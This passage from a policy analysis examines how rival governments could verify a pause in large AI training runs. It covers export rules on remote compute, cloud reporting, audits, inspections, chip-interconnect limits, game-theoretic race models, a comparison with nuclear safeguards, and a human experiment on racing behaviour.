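The rule relies heavily on customer checks. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers' ownership and to treat a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign. Systems that recommend products or posts need no licence, but Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) notes that companies must tell BIS when they use this exemption. BIS's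 summary of the rule does not mention regular reports of how many operations each customer has used.

The rule reduced reporting in one respect. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule removed the special authorisation for overseas data centres, which had required inventory logs and reports twice a year.

The rule's legal basis is also open to dispute. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The bill had not passed when the rule came out.

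Earlier American plans came closer to what a pause would need. The 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and owners of very large clusters to report the clusters' locations. The Commerce Department also proposed requiring cloud providers to report large training runs by foreign customers, but the rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

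Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model's training passes 10²⁵ operations. Cloud providers do not have this duty, so the rule gives the Commission no independent count. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to register certain public services and their algorithms with regulators, but this registration is not a report of computing used. It is unclear whether Chinese cloud providers must report customers' training to the government.

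The American reports go to the US government and the European ones to EU authorities. These reporting duties were not designed to inform a rival, so a pause would need an agreement to share the reports.

### What inspectors and hardware could add

The audit that Avellar and Grunewald describe is not yet used for export controls. They rate its effectiveness as medium, which means it gives meaningful assurance but a sophisticated violator could evade it. Inspectors and new hardware could make evasion harder.

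| Addition | What it could show | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Whether logs, bills and reported operations agree | Feasible within about a year, but the US has no system for accrediting auditors |
| On-site inspection | Whether the chips in the logs are there and working, and how they are connected | Already in use for export controls |
| Re-running logged jobs | Whether a job was what the log describes | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
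| Network taps and power sensors | Whether traffic and power match the declared work | Still needs research and testing |
| Limits on connections between chips | Whether the chips could train a large model together | Needs minor changes to existing technology |

An independent auditor can find errors in a provider's arithmetic and hours missing from its logs. But if the developer and provider have agreed on a false story, both sets of records will match it, and the auditor will need evidence that neither of them produced.

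Inspectors could check the log by picking jobs from it at random and rerunning parts of them in a secure data centre to see whether the results match. If 5 percent of the entries were false and a rerun always exposed a false one, 59 reruns would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Baker and colleagues warn that a violator might design code and data to pass such a test, and they list how to detect this among the unsolved research problems.

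In July 2025, Baker and colleagues proposed network taps and power sensors that could be fitted to existing chips, but both still needed substantial research. Neither is on Avellar and Grunewald's September 2026 list of methods that could be ready within about a year.

Scher and Thiergart suggest making large training runs impractical instead of trying to recognise them. Chips training a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, whereas sending text answers to customers requires very little. Engineers could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything outside. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code.

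A developer with 20,000 chips would then have about 156 groups that could still serve customers but could not efficiently train one large model together. This arrangement seems especially useful to a developer that wants to prove it has stopped, because its rival would not have to trust its logs. It would not prevent small runs, since a single group of H100s at 40 percent utilisation could reach 10²⁴ operations in a little over seven months. New training methods that exchange less data could also make it easier to train a large model across groups.

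### Whether reports can confirm a stop

Reports can come close to confirming a stop when a developer gives up its rented chips. If it cancels its booking for 20,000 chips and the provider rents them to unrelated customers, the developer can't keep training on them. It may also have to wait to get them back, so the stop is harder to reverse than if the chips sat idle. The rival still needs to know that the new customers are unrelated to the developer, and that the developer hasn't booked the same number of chips elsewhere.

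Confirmation is harder if the developer keeps its chips and uses them to serve customers. Suppose it has 100,000 chips, with the same speed and utilisation as before, which perform 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. If auditors can match 95 percent of this to permitted work, the remaining 5 percent is 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. That is too little for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so auditors could rule one out for that period, but it is enough for 17 runs of 10²⁴. To rule out even one run of that size, they would have to account for all but 0.3 percent of the work, which is probably beyond any method based on power use and typical utilisation. If they relied on repeating jobs, they would need about 1,000 repeats for a 95 percent chance of finding a false entry when 0.3 percent of the log was false, compared with 59 when 5 percent was false.

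Reports are much better evidence that a developer has stopped its largest training runs than that it has stopped its experiments. A developer that uses more compute to serve customers could hide more training within the same percentage error. To be believed, a developer could reduce this problem by serving customers from a separate site with slow connections between groups of chips, and switching off the rest of its chips.

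Even a perfect account covers only declared chips, so auditors would also need a chip count to check whether the developer had others. With both the account and the count, a rival could have good evidence of a stop for the first time. As of late 2026, no American, European or Chinese rule appears to require companies to open their logs to a foreign government, so the rival would still have to persuade the other side's companies to do it.

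## Whether the predictions hold under real monitoring

As long as rival governments can't count each other's chips or read each other's logs, their monitors will miss a good deal. The effect depends on coverage and lag, and nobody appears to have published either figure for satellite imagery, chip tracking or provider reports, alone or combined. Values assumed from the known limits of these methods still allow a rough test of the predictions.

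### Three monitoring regimes

Every number in this table is an assumption.

| Regime | Chance of ever confirming a stop | Average lag for a stop | Chance of ever catching a violation | Lag for a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagery alone | 10% | 6 months | 5% | 1 year |
| Imagery and chip tracking | 20% | 6 months | 30% | 1 year |
| Both, with provider reports and inspections | 70% | 3 months | 70% | 6 months |

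The detection estimate for stops is only 10 percent with imagery because images can't show whether a data center is training models or serving customers. The estimate for violations is only 5 percent because a rival that knows what satellite images show would cheat at small sites, or in a known building that is busy anyway.

Chip tracking would stop a violator from buying chips freely, but the violator would keep the chips it already owned. Because researchers don't know where most existing chips are, the 30 percent may be generous.

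Nobody has built the system in the last row, and its technical parts still need research. The proposals from Baker and colleagues also cover only the use of thousands of chips for several months, so they would not cover a run of 10²⁴ operations on 1,000 chips.

A side gains by stopping first if the product of trust, coverage and the speed of news is high enough. The next table shows how likely it must be that the rival is rational for a side to gain this way. It uses the second set of assumed values from earlier (a discount rate of 0.3, a gain of 0.5 from a side's own progress and a loss of 0.25 from its rival's), and assumes they are yearly rates.

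| Hazard per year | Imagery alone | Imagery and chip tracking | Both, with reports and inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | No trust is enough | No trust is enough | 50% |
| 0.9 | No trust is enough | No trust is enough | 27% |
| 1.2 | No trust is enough | 78% | 17% |

These races are very dangerous, since a hazard of 0.6 means a 45 percent chance of disaster within a year. At a hazard below 0.5, a side in this example would keep racing even if it knew its rival had stopped, so monitoring would make no difference.

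Coverage affects the trust needed more than detection speed does. At a hazard of 0.6, the full regime needs 70 percent trust with 50 percent coverage, and 39 percent trust with 90 percent coverage. Halving the detection lag to six weeks lowers the trust needed only from 50 to 44 percent. If all the rates applied per decade instead of per year, the lag would matter even less, and imagery with chip tracking would still fail at the lowest hazard.

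A stop on an agreed date doesn't depend on confirmation in the same way. With the same values and a hazard of 0.6, it needs about 57 percent trust under either of the weaker regimes and about 72 percent under the full one, because better monitoring makes it more tempting to wait for proof. The prediction that better detection can hurt therefore still holds when coverage is incomplete. At 60 percent trust, moving from either weaker regime to the full one makes a first stop possible but rules out an agreed stop.

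The table below covers a separate test, whether a pause can be kept going. It compares the coverage an agreement needs with the coverage assumed for each regime, using the earlier pacing example with one unit of time set to ten years.

| Hazard per year | Coverage needed with a six-month lag | Coverage needed with a one-year lag | Regimes that meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 92% | No coverage is enough | None |
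| 7% | 72% | 81% | None, though the full regime comes close |
| 8% | 50% | 56% | Full regime |
| 9% | 26% | 29% | Full regime, and barely imagery with chip tracking |

In this example, a danger of 10 percent or more is enough on its own to deter cheating. Trust doesn't appear in the table because the model assumes both sides are rational. A rival that intends to keep developing whatever happens would cheat under all three regimes, and even the full regime would miss the cheating 30 percent of the time.

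The result depends mostly on the chance of catching a violation where the rival would choose to commit it. If that chance were 50 percent in the full regime instead of 70, the agreement would narrowly fail at a hazard of 8 percent a year. The hazard has the next largest effect, since raising it from 7 to 9 percent a year cuts the required coverage from 72 to 26 percent. At a hazard of 7 percent, halving the lag from a year to six months cuts the required coverage only from 81 to 72 percent. The chance of detection and the hazard are also the inputs with the least evidence behind them.

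### The nuclear safeguards standard

Nuclear inspectors have worked with explicit goals of this kind for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safeguards Glossary* defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency's traditional goal is to detect the diversion of that much within one month if the material is ready to use in a weapon, three months if it is in spent fuel, and a year if it needs further enrichment. Inspectors have usually planned for a detection probability of about 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of at most about 5 percent.

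If monitors of an AI pause could achieve 90 percent coverage and a lag of one month, the pacing agreement would hold at a hazard of 6 percent a year but fail at 5.5 percent. The nuclear standard is therefore better than anything in the three regimes, but it would not keep a pause in place between sides that thought the danger was modest.

The nuclear goals follow from conversion time, which is how long a state needs to turn the material into a weapon component. This is about a week for plutonium metal and one to three months for material in spent fuel. These times change little from year to year, but a secret AI project in Gan's model needs less and less time as a pause goes on, so inspectors would have to keep tightening their goal.

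The number of chips a violator needs also falls as algorithms improve, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be as useful to a bomb maker in ten years as it is now.

Inspectors would need to check what the chips are being used for as well as whether they are all present. A state that diverts plutonium leaves a gap in its inventory, but a developer can break a pause without moving any chips. Inspectors could find every registered chip in place and working while the chips were being used to train a forbidden model.

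The 90 percent figure is for material that inspectors already know about. It is a poor guide to their chance of finding a secret plant, as Iraq's weapons program showed. This limitation would be at least as serious for AI, since a container of chips has no radioactive signature.

Baker and colleagues point out that under an AI agreement, as in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors could presume that a state refusing to cooperate had broken the rules. A state then couldn't avoid detection by refusing inspectors entry, though it could still hide a facility from them.

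### Algorithms keep improving

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm's technology stays fixed once the firm stops. But under a compute pause, researchers could keep finding methods that get more out of the same chips.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that improvements in such methods between 2012 and 2023 halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, with a 95 percent range of roughly 5 to 14 months. The table applies this range to a secret project that starts two years into a pause, has a tenth of an open program's compute and never gets more chips. The last column uses Gan's equations and treats halving the compute needed as equivalent to doubling the number of chips.

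| Time for needed compute to halve | Fall in needed compute over two years | Months to build a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | None | 55 |
| 14 months | 3.3-fold | 23 |
| 8 months | 8-fold | 14 |
| 5 months | 28-fold | 8 |

Freezing chip purchases therefore gains much less time than it would if algorithms didn't improve. At the middle estimate, hidden chips that couldn't produce the lead in four years at the old algorithmic efficiency could produce it in a little over one year.

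The true figure during a pause might be lower. Researchers test new methods by running experiments, so a pause that stopped the larger experiments would slow them down. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) also found that most of the past gains it could explain came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. A small secret project would gain less from such changes than a large open one. But both estimates describe years in which people did nearly all the research. If a pause let developers keep using finished models as researchers, progress could be faster than before.

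Continued progress would also reduce the value of a successful pause. Suppose algorithmic work alone moves both sides forward at a fifth of full speed, and the hazard also falls to a fifth of its full-speed level. In the stationary example with the paper's values, a joint stop is then worth 4 instead of 10, which is still much better than the 1.18 from racing. But disaster remains certain in the long run, and a monitor that correctly reported idle chips would not show whether progress had stopped.

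### Unequal rivals, and more than two

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's first paper start level and see each other equally well. The United States and China do neither.

A follower's disadvantage gives a paused leader some time, but how much depends on why the follower is behind. In Gan's model, the follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress by learning from the leader and needs 12 months to make up its six-month lag. With the same lag but as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Estimates of how many months China is behind are therefore not enough to determine how quickly monitors would have to detect a violation.

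In this model, a leader that slows down alone can make the world less safe. Gan tests a monthly limit on risk that applies only to the leader while the follower races. The limit lowers the leader's own probability of causing a catastrophe but raises the global probability, because the leader slows down late, when the follower can catch up at a dangerously high capability.

A difference in openness could be enough to start a pause but not to keep one. Suppose China could confirm 70 percent of American stops within three months on average, while the United States could confirm only 20 percent of Chinese stops within six. At a hazard of 0.6, the United States could gain by stopping first if it thought China was at least 50 percent likely to be rational, while China could not gain by stopping first however much it trusted the United States. Once a pause began, the United States would still be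 poorly placed to catch China if China resumed in secret.

With more than two rivals, Fudenberg and Koh's ceiling still holds if everyone sees every stop at once and all are known to be rational. Delayed detection and doubts about rationality do more damage when there are more rivals, because the full danger remains as long as any firm keeps racing. Suppose each rival has an 80 percent chance of being rational and a 70 percent chance of hearing about the stop. If these chances are independent, the probability that every rival follows is 56 percent with one rival, about 31 percent with two, and about 18 percent with three. At a hazard of 0.6 and an average lag of three months, the first firm needs this probability to be at least 35 percent, so it would stop first against one rival but not against two. It would also have to wait longer with more rivals. With three, the last would hear about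 the stop after five and a half months on average.

A government could reduce the number of rivals by imposing the same rule on all companies in its territory, but it would still have to deal with companies elsewhere.

The danger may also depend on how many firms are racing. In an extension, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each additional firm adds to the hazard. The ceiling then depends on the hazard one firm creates alone, because that is all the last firm racing faces. If one firm alone created half the hazard in the worked score contest, the ceiling would rise from 3.47 to about 5.2. The early stops would make the race somewhat safer, so the remaining firm would have less reason to end it.

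### How dangerous the race is, and whether the danger ends

Estimates of the hazard differ enough to change whether monitoring could help rivals stop. Gan's baseline uses a 75 percent probability of catastrophe over 18 months of rapid progress, taken from the AI Futures Project, and Gan also reports results for 25 percent. These correspond to average hazards of about 0.92 and 0.19 a year. In the example used for the three regimes, a side wants to join a stop only if the hazard is above 0.5. Monitoring could therefore help two sides to stop at the higher estimate, but at the lower one each would prefer to keep going even if monitoring were perfect.

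Even two sides that agreed on the 75 percent might not want to stop early. Gan places three-quarters of the cumulative hazard in the last three months, so the average hazard over the first 15 months is only about 0.28 a year. If the sides considered only the current hazard, as the stopping rule in *Racing to Ruin* requires, they would not want a pause until there was little time left to verify one.

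*Racing to Ruin* also assumes that the danger ends when development stops. That seems doubtful for AI, because a company that stops training may keep running a dangerous model. In Gan's baseline, half the hazard comes from training stronger systems and half from running powerful ones. A pause immediately ends only the first half. The second half falls gradually as safety research continues, and each year of research at the normal pace cuts the hazard to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise have been.

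Fudenberg and Koh work out what happens if the danger never falls. Suppose the hazard stays forever at the level set by the most advanced technology anyone has built. Stopping then prevents only the additional danger from going further, so a firm compares its gain from advancing with

λ′ / (r + λ),

where λ′ is how fast the permanent hazard rises as the technology advances. It continues as long as its proportional gain in profit is larger.

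The hazard λ is in the denominator, so a higher hazard can prolong the race. Suppose the discount rate is 3 percent, and another year of development would raise profits by 15 percent but add one percentage point to the permanent hazard. If the hazard is already 2 percent a year, the extra point cuts the value of future profits by about 17 percent, and the firm does better to stop. If the hazard is 7 percent, the firm has less expected future profit to lose. The extra point then cuts its value by only about 9 percent, and the firm does better to continue.

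This reverses a hopeful result of the basic model, in which greater danger always lowers the ceiling. In the worked score contest, λ′/(r + λ) cannot exceed 0.4, while two tied firms gain 0.8 by advancing. The theorem therefore gives no limit on the race, although the same contest had a ceiling of 3.47 when stopping ended the danger. Fudenberg and Koh prove the result only for perfect monitoring, so nobody has yet shown how a persistent hazard and slow detection interact.

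*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models a danger that persists during a pause but ends once safety research catches up. With the values used for the pacing example and a constant hazard of 9 percent a year, two firms that could bind themselves to pause together would gain from it only if safety research caught up within about 15 months. If it took longer, they would do better to race, even with perfect monitoring. At a hazard of 15 percent a year, the limit rises to about 27 months, because waiting eventually removes the danger and so is worth more when the danger is greater.

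Safety research during a pause may matter as much as detection. In Gan's example, if both sides verifiably do matching safety research, the agreement can last until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. Monitors would have to distinguish that research from forbidden work on capabilities, which may be harder than counting chips.

### What people did in a simulated race

The theory assumes that a rational rival will reliably stop once it sees the other side stop. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a related question with people playing for points. The experiment paired online participants, each acting as a company, who chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2 or 2.4 depending on the rival's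 choice, compared with 0.6 or 1 for Safe. After five rounds, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending each round, and the player in front when it ended won 100 points.

A winner could lose everything to a setback, and each Unsafe choice made that more likely. A player who always chose Unsafe faced a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of a setback, depending on the group. The researchers recruited 471 people, and 340 finished. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 players.

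Neither of the researchers' preregistered predictions held up. Players were no more cautious when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general taste for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results. Its players appear to have chosen Unsafe more often, although one figure caption reports the opposite of what the test statistics indicate.

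The clearest pattern was that players responded to each other's moves. In the most detailed analyses, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just done so. A player who would choose Unsafe half the time after a Safe move would choose it about 65 percent of the time after an Unsafe one. This gives some support to the idea that restraint encourages restraint, but the effect is far weaker than in the theory, where players are certain to respond. In the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

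The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being ahead was associated with fewer Unsafe choices, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses. When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, being ahead was associated with more Unsafe choices, according to the estimates. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that these later findings are exploratory and do not establish what caused the choices.

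The experiment didn't test detection. Players always saw their rival's last choice, accumulated risk and position, so this information was never late, missing or false. They also couldn't pause, since even Safe development moved them forward. The setback affected only one player, whereas a disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's models ends both sides' payoffs. A closer test would give the two players a shared risk, let them stop, and show each stop to the rival after a random delay, or sometimes not at all. Researchers could then vary the delay and the chance of detection separately, and see whether people wait for proof as the theory predicts.
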